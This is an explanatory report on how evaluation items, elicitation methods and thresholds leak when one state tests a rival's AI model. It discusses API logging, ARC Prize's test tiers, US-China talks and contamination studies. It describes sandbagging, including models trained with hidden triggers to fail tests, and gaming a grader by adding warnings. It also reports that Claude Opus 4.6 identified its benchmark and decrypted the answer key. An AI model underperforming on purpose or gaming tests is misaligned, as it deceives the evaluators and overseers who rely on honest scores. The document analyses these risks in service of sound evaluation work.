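# Leakage of evaluation methods and test content when testing a rival state's AI model

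## What is a test of a foreign AI model, and which parts of it are secret?

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, records the answers, grades them and reports a score. Developers evaluate their own models before release, academic groups publish tests (benchmarks) that anyone can run, and some governments have set up bodies to evaluate models. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4.

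The most obvious reason for a government to test a rival's model is to find out how capable it is, and it doesn't need the rival's consent if the model is public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that countries under an agreement may also want to confirm that each other's AI capabilities are advancing slowly, or to support a claim about some quality of a model. It identifies three main difficulties: making sure the correct model is tested, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the evaluation effective. Security and effectiveness are hard to separate, because a test may stop measuring what it used to measure once the model's developer has its contents.

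The testing state is the one that runs the evaluation. The tested state is the rival whose model it evaluates. The term "tested state" also includes the company that built the model, because a testing state can't count on a foreign developer to keep secrets from its own government.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a state wants to test whether a foreign model could break into computer systems. Its evaluators prepare 100 pieces of software, each with a security flaw, and instruct the model to break into them. For each piece, the evaluators have an answer key, which records the flaw's location and an attack that works, and a grading rule, which defines success. The rule might be a small program that checks whether the model has read out a string of characters from a locked file. A test item is one task together with its answer key or grading rule.

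The tested state would gain a lot from seeing the test items, because its developer could train the model on them. Independent scientists also have reason to want them, since they can't judge whether a test measures hacking ability or mere familiarity with old software unless they can read it. Criminals might learn from some of the tasks. The answer keys are even more useful to anyone who wants to cheat. In fields like virology, the key is often the dangerous part, because plenty of students could ask how to make a pathogen spread better but very few could answer. A developer who knows the grading rules can train its model to satisfy them without teaching it the skill being tested. For example, if the evaluators use a second AI model as grader, and that grader tends to count any answer with a warning in it as a refusal, the developer can make its model look cautious by training it to add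 warnings.

The elicitation method is everything the evaluators do to bring out the model's full ability: the wording of the prompts, the software tools, the number of attempts and amount of computing time they allow, and sometimes extra training to stop the model refusing. It can change the score greatly. If a model has a 5% chance of solving an item on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the item at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-0.05)^k$, which is about 92% for fifty attempts. So two honest evaluators could test the same model on the same items, and one could report that it is nearly harmless while the other reports that it is dangerous. A tested state that learned the method could prepare the model against those particular prompts and tools. It could also use the tools to get more out of its other models, since good elicitation takes much the same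 skills as building a good AI product.

The threshold is the score at which the testing state declares a pass or raises an alarm. Suppose the alarm in the hacking test goes off at 50 items out of 100, and the model can really solve 60. To avoid the alarm, a developer who knows the threshold but not the items has to make the model worse at hacking in general, or teach it to recognize when it is being tested. A developer who knows both only has to teach the model to fail 11 specific items it can solve. The score then drops to 49, but the model remains about as good at hacking outside the test. Evaluators call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The public and allied governments also have a legitimate interest in knowing the threshold, because without it they can't tell what a score of 49 means.

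The raw outputs are the model's answers and, for longer tasks, the full record of what it typed and what the software returned. The testing state needs this record to catch errors in its own grading, and a third government would want it when deciding whether to believe the result. But the record usually lets a reader reconstruct the test item, so the testing state has good reason to withhold it. The final score is the easiest part to publish and reveals little, though results for each item reveal more, particularly to a developer who already has a log of the prompts.

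Evaluators also sort test sets by who could have seen their items. Anyone can read a public test set, usually on the internet, and its items may end up in the training data of later models, intentionally or not. Evaluators use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items in training data. A private test set consists of items that nobody has published or shown to the developer of a tested model. The items in a semi-private test set are also unpublished, but evaluators have sent them to outside companies' systems, which may have recorded them.

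Test items can only become less secret over time. A private set becomes semi-private the first time an evaluator runs it through a foreign company's servers, even if the company promises to delete everything, because the testing state usually can't confirm the deletion. It also matters to a government which company it is, since a set that CAISI had run only on an American developer's servers would be semi-private by this definition but quite possibly still unknown in Beijing.

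### Three separate harms

A leak can do harm in three ways, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

The tested state can train to the test, meaning that it trains its model on known or guessed test content to make the score misstate the model's general ability. It might raise the score to sell the model or impress other governments. In a safety test, it would more likely lower the score or teach the model to refuse the evaluators' exact requests. This mostly distorts later tests, because the developer needs time to retrain the model.

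The tested state can also learn what the testing state knows or fears, and this harm doesn't depend on the model. A government that asks forty questions about one obscure laboratory technique reveals to its rival that it worries about that technique, and perhaps that it has a source who described it. A test item written from secret reporting can expose what intelligence services call sources and methods, which are the people, sensors and techniques they use to gather information.

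Finally, the test can reveal dangerous knowledge. A test item good enough to show whether a model could help build a weapon may contain part of the instructions for building one, and revealing them does the same harm whatever the model scores. The recipient could be the rival government, an engineer at the company who reads the logs, or someone who later steals the logs.

One leaked test item can have all three effects. An example is a task built on a real flaw in widely used software, which the testing state's intelligence agency has found and kept from the manufacturer. If the task leaks, the developer can train the model to handle that flaw in whatever way produces the score it wants. The tested state's intelligence service learns that its rival knows about the flaw, and may work out which past break-ins relied on it. The tested state also gains a working method of breaking into other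 people's computers.

Replacing the leaked item with a new one does a fair amount to make the measurement reliable again, but it can't recover the knowledge that has already leaked, and each new item is another clue to what the testing state is thinking about. Testing only on harmless, well-known material avoids leaking secrets and dangerous knowledge, but the developer may well have seen those items already.

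### Four ways to run the test

How much leaks depends heavily on whose computers run the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, its numerical parameters, the testing state can download this open-weight model and run it on its own computers. If the weights are secret, it can send prompts over an API, a connection to the model on its owner's computers. Two other arrangements need the tested state's cooperation. Inspectors can visit its premises, or both sides can use a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a chip that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

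| Way to run the test | What the testing state sees | What the tested state sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The weights, every output and the model's internal workings; it can also retrain the model | Only what the testing state later publishes | Works only for published models, and the developer may hold a stronger one back |
| API | The answers, sometimes without the model's intermediate reasoning; no weights | Every prompt and every answer, including prompts that form part of the elicitation method; no answer keys or threshold, unless it can infer them | The testing state can't be sure which model is answering |
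| Inspectors on the tested state's premises | Whatever the host agrees to show, possibly including logs, staff and weights | Anything the inspectors load onto the host's machines, and also what they ask for | Each side depends on the other's good conduct in the room |
| Secure enclave | The agreed results, and a signed hardware report (attestation) of which software ran; no weights | The agreed results and the software it approved; no test items | The hardware may not withstand a state that has physical possession of it |

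The enclave row describes how the hardware is meant to work. Scher and Thiergart think such hardware could let two countries run only code that both have approved, without either accessing the other's sensitive data, but they warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. If the tested state reads the testing software before approving it, it also sees any part of the elicitation method or grading rule contained in that software, even if the test items stay sealed.

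When a country tests the other's models without consent, leakage is currently probably a worse problem for China than for the US. Most of the leading American models are closed while China promotes open ones, as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China. American evaluators can therefore download many strong Chinese models and test them without the developer seeing the questions. A Chinese evaluator who wants to test a leading American model usually has to get around a company's restrictions and then send every prompt to that company's servers. This could change if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models, or if the US releases more open models that Chinese evaluators can download. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the US needs more open-source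 models of its own.

The US government already expects rivals to extract information from API traffic. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, which developers can use to train their own (distillation). China called the accusation groundless, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). A leaked evaluation passes information over the same kind of connection, but the model's owner learns from the customer, instead of the customer learning from the owner as alleged here.

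### What the US and China have agreed to discuss

Until the autumn of 2026 this was mostly a problem for governments testing each other's models without permission, but it may now become one for negotiators. President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalize it. Lim and Kok reported that Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and told reporters that the dialogue now existed. He also said the US had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that a first AI dialogue had taken place as part of the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

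Both governments then published summit statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the passages on AI from each. The passages match closely, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". Both say the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, talk again in November, and set up a channel for incidents, but neither mentions testing.

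In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the US expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times reported this in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), carrying a Reuters story. This is the firmest public statement on testing so far, but it is only an American official's expectation of what the two sides will discuss.

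The Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 doesn't seem to have taken it further. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described an understanding that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That article contains nothing about evaluating models. Neither government appears to have published an official summary of a separate November session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

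Neither country has publicly committed to letting the other test its models before release, sharing test items, adopting a common threshold or accepting the other's results. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

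General best practices, such as testing before release, keeping records and using outside experts, are probably easy to exchange. But the practices that affect a score most are elicitation methods, the techniques for getting the most out of a model. An American evaluator who explained these in detail would be telling Chinese developers what to prepare for and giving them some help with building better products. A Chinese evaluator would face the same problem with American developers.

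Anything more ambitious would need claims that the other side can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how broad AI governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary ways of verifying them: by oversight, by proof and through infrastructure. A test result could be one such claim, such as that a named model, given named tools and fifty attempts per item, scores below 50 on a particular set of 100 items. To check it, the other government would have to know that the set is fair and that the developer hasn't trained on it. The obvious way to show that the set is fair is to let the tested state see the items, but this makes it much harder to establish that the developer hasn't trained on them. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and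 that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

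## How do test questions reach the party being tested?

The simplest way for a developer to get a test item is to receive it from the evaluator, which happens whenever someone tests a closed model over an API. Items also reach developers through published examples, people who have worked on the test, inspections, and models that can search the web.

### From a prompt to training data

Suppose an American evaluator runs the 100-item hacking test over the API of a closed Chinese model. Encryption protects each prompt from eavesdroppers in transit, but the developer's server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The server may then use automated filters to check the prompt for misuse. The developer will usually log both the prompt and the model's answer to help fix faults and catch abusive customers.

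Long tasks leak more than single questions. In a hacking test, the flawed software can run on the evaluator's own computer, but the evaluator's program has to send the results of the model's commands back in the next prompt. The log therefore comes to describe the test environment. If the model breaks in and reads out the secret string, the log also records the string and a working solution. Fifty attempts at each item leave fifty of these records, which also reveal how many attempts the evaluator allows.

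To use the log for training, the developer has to find the test items among the ordinary traffic. This is probably easy if the evaluator sends 100 tasks in the same format from one account in one evening, and harder if it spreads them over many accounts in other names. The developer then needs answers, which it can get without the testing state's answer key. It can take them from successful attempts, pay experts to write them, or have a stronger model try each item many times. After that it can add the items, or reworded versions, to the training data for its next model.

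Test items can also enter training data accidentally, and academics took that risk on a large scale in ChatGPT's first year. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) looked for papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 that had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models. Of the 255 papers they found, 212 were relevant. For each of these, they identified which datasets the researchers had used, how much of each, and whether they had used the ChatGPT website or the API. OpenAI's terms let it train on what people typed into the website, but from March 2023 the terms excluded API traffic.

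Ninety of the papers had used the website. Together they exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models, including more than 95% of the samples in roughly half of the benchmarks. The total is a rough estimate. It could be too high, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used the whole dataset unless it mentioned sampling. It could also be too low, because it leaves out experiments that nobody wrote up. Balloccu and colleagues showed that OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on this material, but not that it did so.

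Some of the exposed datasets had never been public, so OpenAI may have been the only organization besides the researchers to hold them. For several papers, researchers had also included the correct answers in their prompts. Questions can be useful for training even without answers. Balloccu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model's performance improved after training on task text and instructions alone. They advise researchers to read the provider's data policy and use the API instead of the website. That's sensible for an academic who trusts OpenAI to follow its own policy, but it does little for a government that distrusts the company whose model it is testing.

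### What zero data retention covers

A company that promises not to train on API traffic may still store it. Zero data retention is a stronger promise, under which the provider doesn't keep the prompts and answers after it has handled the request. The promise can't cover the processing itself, because the server has to hold the text in memory while it works on the request.

It also may not stop the provider's filters from reading the prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what happened when evaluators ran Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They reported that the model refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the middle of a task. Software that can do this could also count how many questions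 each customer asks about each subject. Whether the provider may keep those counts depends on the wording of the contract.

A rival state can't check a company's promise to delete its test prompts, mainly because it sees the same thing from outside whether the company deletes a prompt or secretly copies it. Even if the company let auditors search its storage, they could only confirm that the prompts were missing from the places they searched. A copy might be on another machine, or with an intelligence service that taps the traffic before it reaches the company's normal systems, and the company's own managers might not know about it. An ordinary business accepts this uncertainty because it can sue a provider that breaks the contract, and because the provider would lose customers if the copying became public. The threat of lawsuits and lost customers is much weaker when the provider's own government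 wants the copy.

The promise is still worth having because it should prevent accidental leaks, in which a company's routine handling of logs carries test items into training data. Testers probably shouldn't rely on it much against a deliberate effort by the tested state.

### ARC Prize's three tiers

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has published unusually detailed rules on the exposure of its tasks. Its *Official Testing Policy* divides them into public, semi-private and private tasks. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of grids. The model has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games instead.

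Anyone can download the public tasks and use them for research or development. The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to score leading commercial models, which it reaches over APIs. It requires a zero data retention agreement from every provider it tests, signs confidentiality agreements where they apply, and turns off web search. It still acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time", which is why it calls the set semi-private. Its other main defense is to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

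Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks, which the foundation uses for a competition. Competitors hand over their systems for testing, so the questions don't have to be sent to developers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning systems in this year's competition are open source and can run offline, and that the best of them scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the foundation's technical report, says that the semi-private and private sets of ARC-AGI-2 have 120 tasks each, and calls the private set only "theoretically free from leakage".

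Under these rules, the strongest commercial models aren't normally tested on the best-protected questions. A government that wants to test a closed foreign model has to decide whether to withhold its best questions too.

ARC Prize also limits its testing of public models to those from sources it considers trustworthy. It requires a commercial API to bring in more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with that many paying customers has to build a model that is good at more than the benchmark. It also builds personal and contractual relationships with the labs. A testing state can't be this selective, since the developers it trusts least may be the ones it most needs to test.

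The ARC Prize Foundation tests Chinese models, and its *Results* list includes models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. If the creator of an open model doesn't offer an API, the foundation uses another company that hosts the model. This may keep the tasks from the developer, but it shows them to the host. A government with enough computers can download the weights and run the model itself, so that neither the developer nor an outside host sees the tasks.

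### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

ARC Prize's retention rule soon conflicted with a safety measure. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and kept all traffic to the model for 30 days. The newsletter article *Fable 5, why retention is the new normal* explains that retention helps a company detect an attacker who sends hundreds of variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through, a pattern the company can't see if it looks at requests one at a time. The policy applied on every platform that offered the model, so an evaluator couldn't avoid it by using a cloud company.

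*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms, but said it would post the results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The article refers to a "private test set", but under the foundation's policy a commercial model would have been tested on the semi-private tasks.

ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5, and its results list now shows scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with none for ARC-AGI-3. These are almost certainly scores on the semi-private sets, because the list's figures for a later Anthropic model match the semi-private scores in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

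It's less clear what ended the deadlock, since the list gives neither the test's date nor its terms. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that customers had also objected to the June policy, and that in September Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 with safeguards that it said gave them the same privacy as zero data retention. That may have satisfied the foundation. But some testing of the Fable models must have happened earlier, possibly on public tasks, because in July The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cited ARC Prize scores of around 20% for them on ARC-AGI-3.

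The foundation could refuse partly because a good ARC score is useful publicity for a developer. A government looking for dangerous abilities in a rival's model has much less leverage, since the rival may be glad to avoid the test. A developer with good defenses against misuse may also be especially reluctant to delete the government's prompts, because a series of requests to break into software or modify a virus looks like an attack whether it comes from a criminal or a government evaluator.

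### Published examples and papers

Evaluators often reveal part of a test on purpose. A government that reports a foreign model is dangerous will want to show a few sample questions, and scientists who work on a benchmark publish some to explain it. The model's developers can learn from these samples even if the other questions stay secret.

ARC-AGI offers some evidence that test material can reach a model through its training data. The foundation's software presents each puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colors. Yet when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one of the puzzles, its written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC assigns them. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They couldn't tell whether it had been included by accident or on purpose, or how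 much it had helped. This could have happened without anyone leaking a private task. If the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, practice on the public ones can raise the private score.

A developer may be able to prepare for a test using only its published format. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model scored 30.2% on it, compared with a previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles without having any of the actual tasks. The model's gains on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, were much smaller, which fits that explanation. However, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

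The ARC Prize Foundation also publishes its testing software, so developers know nearly everything about the test except the hidden tasks. This policy lets outsiders check the procedure and is reasonable for grid puzzles, but for a hacking test it would mean publishing much of the elicitation method. The foundation is stricter about repeated testing, and tells providers not to use its evaluations as a development tool. That also limits what a developer could learn by submitting successive versions and comparing their scores.

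### People who have seen the test

Few people can write good test questions in a field like virology, and they may also advise AI companies. A test also needs graders, programmers and, for a foreign model, perhaps translators.

A test also needs human test-takers if the evaluator wants to compare the model with people. Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten members of the general public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task. The benchmark's private tasks are therefore withheld from AI companies, but some people outside the foundation have seen them. A government could use staff with security clearances, though it might struggle to find enough cleared experts in fields such as virology.

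A test can be insecure even if nearly everyone who works on it is reliable, because small risks add up quickly. Suppose 40 people see a test during its life, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a substantial part of it, through bribery, carelessness or a stolen laptop. The chance of at least one leak is then $1-(1-0.01)^{40}$, or about 33%. The 40 people and the 1% chance are invented figures, and real leaks aren't independent, since all 40 people may keep their files on the same badly protected server.

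Contractors who supply the computers for a test can be as important as those who write the questions. ARC Prize runs its competition on Kaggle, which Google owns, and also tests Google's Gemini models. The private tasks are presumably stored on Kaggle's machines, and if so, their secrecy depends partly on the separation between Kaggle and the Gemini developers. There is no sign that anyone has abused this arrangement, but a testing state would want to know who owned the servers that held its questions.

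Five AI labs were also sponsoring ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize announced its verification program. The foundation says sponsors get no privileged access to hidden tasks. Its board members and staff must disclose shareholdings, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs at labs whose models it tests, and anyone with such an interest must stay out of decisions about that lab. These rules mainly protect against bias. An employee who moves to a developer may still remember the questions, although a confidentiality agreement may discourage the employee from repeating them.

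### Inspectors on the premises

On-site inspection has the same problem as testing through an API. The developer doesn't want its weights to leave the building and the inspectors don't want to give up their test items, but the model has to process the items on some computer. If the inspectors load them onto the host's machine, the host may be able to record the screen, the memory or the network traffic. Wiping the disk afterwards only works if the inspectors know every place where the machine wrote data. If they keep the items on their own laptop and connect it to the host's system, they still have to send each prompt over the cable to that system.

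The inspectors could insist on supplying all the hardware, but then the host would have to load its secret weights onto a rival's machine. Secure enclaves are intended to avoid this problem. Without one, the inspectors can at least trace the cables, keep phones out of the room, and withhold the test questions until the last minute. These precautions make copying harder than it is over an API, where the evaluator sees nothing of the developer's equipment, but the host can still learn from what the inspectors ask for.

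### Models that look for the test

A model with web access can sometimes find the answers itself. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions about information that is hard to find online. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted in *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), that the benchmark's answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model may come across one of these pages while honestly searching for an answer.

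Anthropic's account of its own tests, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, reports 11 cases in a multi-agent setup in which answers had come from benchmark material. Most were ordinary leaks of the kind just described, but in two, Claude Opus 4.6 deduced that it was being tested. After searching without success, it began to suspect that the question came from a benchmark, went through the ones it knew, and identified BrowseComp, though nobody had told it which test it was taking. It then found the benchmark's published code and an encrypted copy of the answers, and wrote a program to decrypt them.

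The effect on the score was small. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran the 11 problems, the model still got eight right. Anthropic corrected the scores of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for similar reasons. The Decoder reported that Anthropic didn't consider the behavior an alignment failure, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, but did see it as a warning of how far a model may go to complete a task.

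A government can prevent this kind of recovery by keeping its answer keys, including encrypted copies, off the internet. But a model with web access also sends information out. Some shopping sites automatically create a lasting public page for each search, even when they sell nothing that matches. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* describes one such page, whose address contained most of a detailed query about a teenager's first blog post from 2006. A later model or a person could find that page and learn what was searched for. ARC Prize says it keeps web search off because of this outward leak.

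A testing state that downloads a rival's open model can run it on its own computers in a locked building, but letting the model search the live web could undo much of that advantage. Fragments of the test items would go to search engines and to any site the model visits, some of which may be in the tested state. The testing state could instead cut the connection and give the model a saved copy of part of the web. That would keep the queries inside the building, but the model might do better or worse on the real internet than on a few million saved pages.

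## How much can a leaked test change a score?

The share of test items that has leaked limits how far a developer can move the score. Suppose a model can solve a share $p$ of a test's items, and a random share $f$ of the items has leaked. If the developer trains the model to get every leaked item right, the score rises to $p+f(1-p)$. If it trains the model to get every leaked item wrong, the score falls to $p(1-f)$. In the hacking test described earlier, the model can solve 60 of the 100 items and the alarm goes off at 50. A leak of 20 random items would let the developer raise the score to about 68 or lower it to about 48, which is too low to set off the alarm.

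This assumes that the training works perfectly and changes nothing outside the leaked items. Neither is quite true in practice.

### Looking strong and looking harmless

A developer can raise its model's score only by giving the model something new, even if that is just the test answers. The developer also runs some risk of being caught, because users will notice if the model is worse than advertised.

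Lowering a score is easier than raising it. Any model can fail a task, and the developer doesn't need the answer key to teach it to refuse or make a plausible mistake. Ordinary customers are unlikely to notice, and the developer can keep using the model's full ability elsewhere.

If an agreement limits dangerous abilities, the tested state has little reason to inflate its score on a hacking test, since a high score would put it in breach. The bigger danger is a falsely low score, which could lead the testing state to keep respecting limits that its rival has already broken. Inflation would still matter for tests on which a high score suggests compliance, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses. But most published measurements are of inflated ability scores, because companies compete for those, and there is much less evidence on deliberately low scores.

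### Models trained to fail

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment, a contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute with the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. To show that these two still had the ability, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when the trigger was present. The other three models were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages while reasoning. A second team acted as evaluators and had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

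One of the two underperforming models failed in many subjects. The other failed only on a set of hacking exercises, which is close to the result a state would want if it were evading a limit on hacking ability.

The evaluators had the models' weights and 160 person-hours, but at first they weren't allowed to train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They wrote that they were confident about deploying only one model, which was one of the two underperformers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

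Training was better at restoring the hidden ability than at exposing the cheating. A single correct worked example from the relevant test brought back full performance in every underperforming model. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that an ability had been hidden. The AI Security Institute's project summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, points out that outside testers often don't have the access needed to train a model. A testing state that has downloaded a rival's weights has that access, but it still needs a correct solution to a task of the right kind.

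The team that built the underperforming models never trained them on the tasks the evaluators would use. It trained the hacking model on made-up tasks of a similar kind. So keeping test items secret doesn't rule out deliberate failure, because a developer may only need to know a test's subject and usual format. With a leak, the developer can target the exact items and needs no trigger.

It's hard to say how often evaluators would miss such a model in practice, because the contest had one team of evaluators and both underperforming models came from the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Taylor and colleagues think that models with a built-in trigger may be easier to restore than ones that underperform for other reasons. The rules also barred the first team from training its models to defeat tools that look at a model's internal workings, which a real state would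 be free to do.

Later work found that models also keep their abilities under other training methods. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes models made to underperform by four methods, ranging from written instructions to retraining their internal representations. All four kept their accuracy when they were supposed to answer honestly. The researchers could also bring out the hidden ability without changing the weights, by intervening in the model's computation as it ran, but this too requires more than API access.

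### How much memorized items add

There is much better evidence on score inflation, because researchers can deliberately leak a test to a model and count the copies. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which has 5,000 competition math problems with worked solutions, into the training text. The models then had to write out solutions to the same problems.

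With up to 10 copies in their training text, the models still solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. A hundred copies would be about 2% of the largest model's training text, which is far more than a developer would likely include by accident but easy to include on purpose.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell back to the level of models that had never seen the test. The contaminated models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics. Their scores also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each next word. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models that had seen ten copies or fewer. Scores fell most on problems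 with long solutions, because one wrong word can lead the model away from the memorized text.

Rewording the leaked questions may not be a reliable remedy, because these models were so small that they could hardly solve a single problem without the leak. They had no real skill to combine with the memorized material. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the amounts may differ for larger models. In their experiments, larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

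Rewording the tasks reduced the gain from leakage much less in an experiment on larger models. Singh (2026) built 2,048 small database and programming tasks for *LeakScale*, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended on an arbitrary private fact, so a model couldn't work it out by skill. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for half of the tasks, and compared their accuracy on the same tasks. Training on the relevant fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from a chance level of 25%, on Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, which have 7 billion and 31 billion parameters. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording, but fell to 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh rebuilt the tasks in a different but equivalent form.

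The two results probably differ because Schaeffer's models memorized long passages, and rewording interrupts their recall, while Singh's models learned a fact, which is just as useful however the evaluator phrases the question. A hacking test is closer to Singh's case, because a model that has learned where a program's flaw is can use that knowledge under any instructions. Singh's experiment is better evidence that a gain can survive rewording than of how large the gain would be in a real test, because the size of the effect depends on how strongly the training changed the models.

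### When a gap isn't contamination

Xiao and Cheng (2026) give a larger figure in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They reanalyzed 74 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that other researchers had trained under known conditions. After correcting for the same difference in an untouched model, they found that models trained on a leaked test scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original questions than on reworded ones. The effect varied a lot between models, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

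On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, clean models, which had no leaked questions in their training data, also scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version because the rewording made the questions harder. Without the correction, Xiao and Cheng would have reported contamination nearly everywhere.

A testing state can easily misread a gap between public and private test scores. If a rival's model does well on a public benchmark and badly on the state's private test, the developer may have trained on the public one, or the private questions may just be harder. The same caution applies to DeepSeek V4's public and private scores. To tell the two explanations apart, the state at least needs to know how other models do on both tests, preferably models that couldn't have seen either.

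Xiao and Cheng also looked at 47 publicly released models and found that scoring them on reworded questions hardly changed their ranking. This is reassuring for finding out which of two countries has the better model. It doesn't help much with an agreement that sets a fixed limit, because compliance depends on the score itself.

It may also be out of date, because the 47 models come from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which are old by late-2026 standards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines base models (models before their final rounds of training) on 20 benchmarks and reports that some can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt. Giving those items zero credit substantially lowered some scores and did change the ranking. This probably overcorrects, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorized.

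### Practicing on similar questions

The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggested that a developer with enough similar questions may not need the real ones. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Users keep asking new questions, so there is no fixed test to leak. But companies that run their own models for the site receive the questions users ask those models.

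*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on Arena data raises a model's score on Arena questions. The team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data taken from the Arena. They tested each version on 500 difficult Arena questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The share of contests won against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data brought no general improvement. Part of the gain on Arena questions may come from users asking the same questions again. In the paper's sample, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

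The Arena also let some companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the result they liked best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 16 more on the site's separate ranking of models that handle images.

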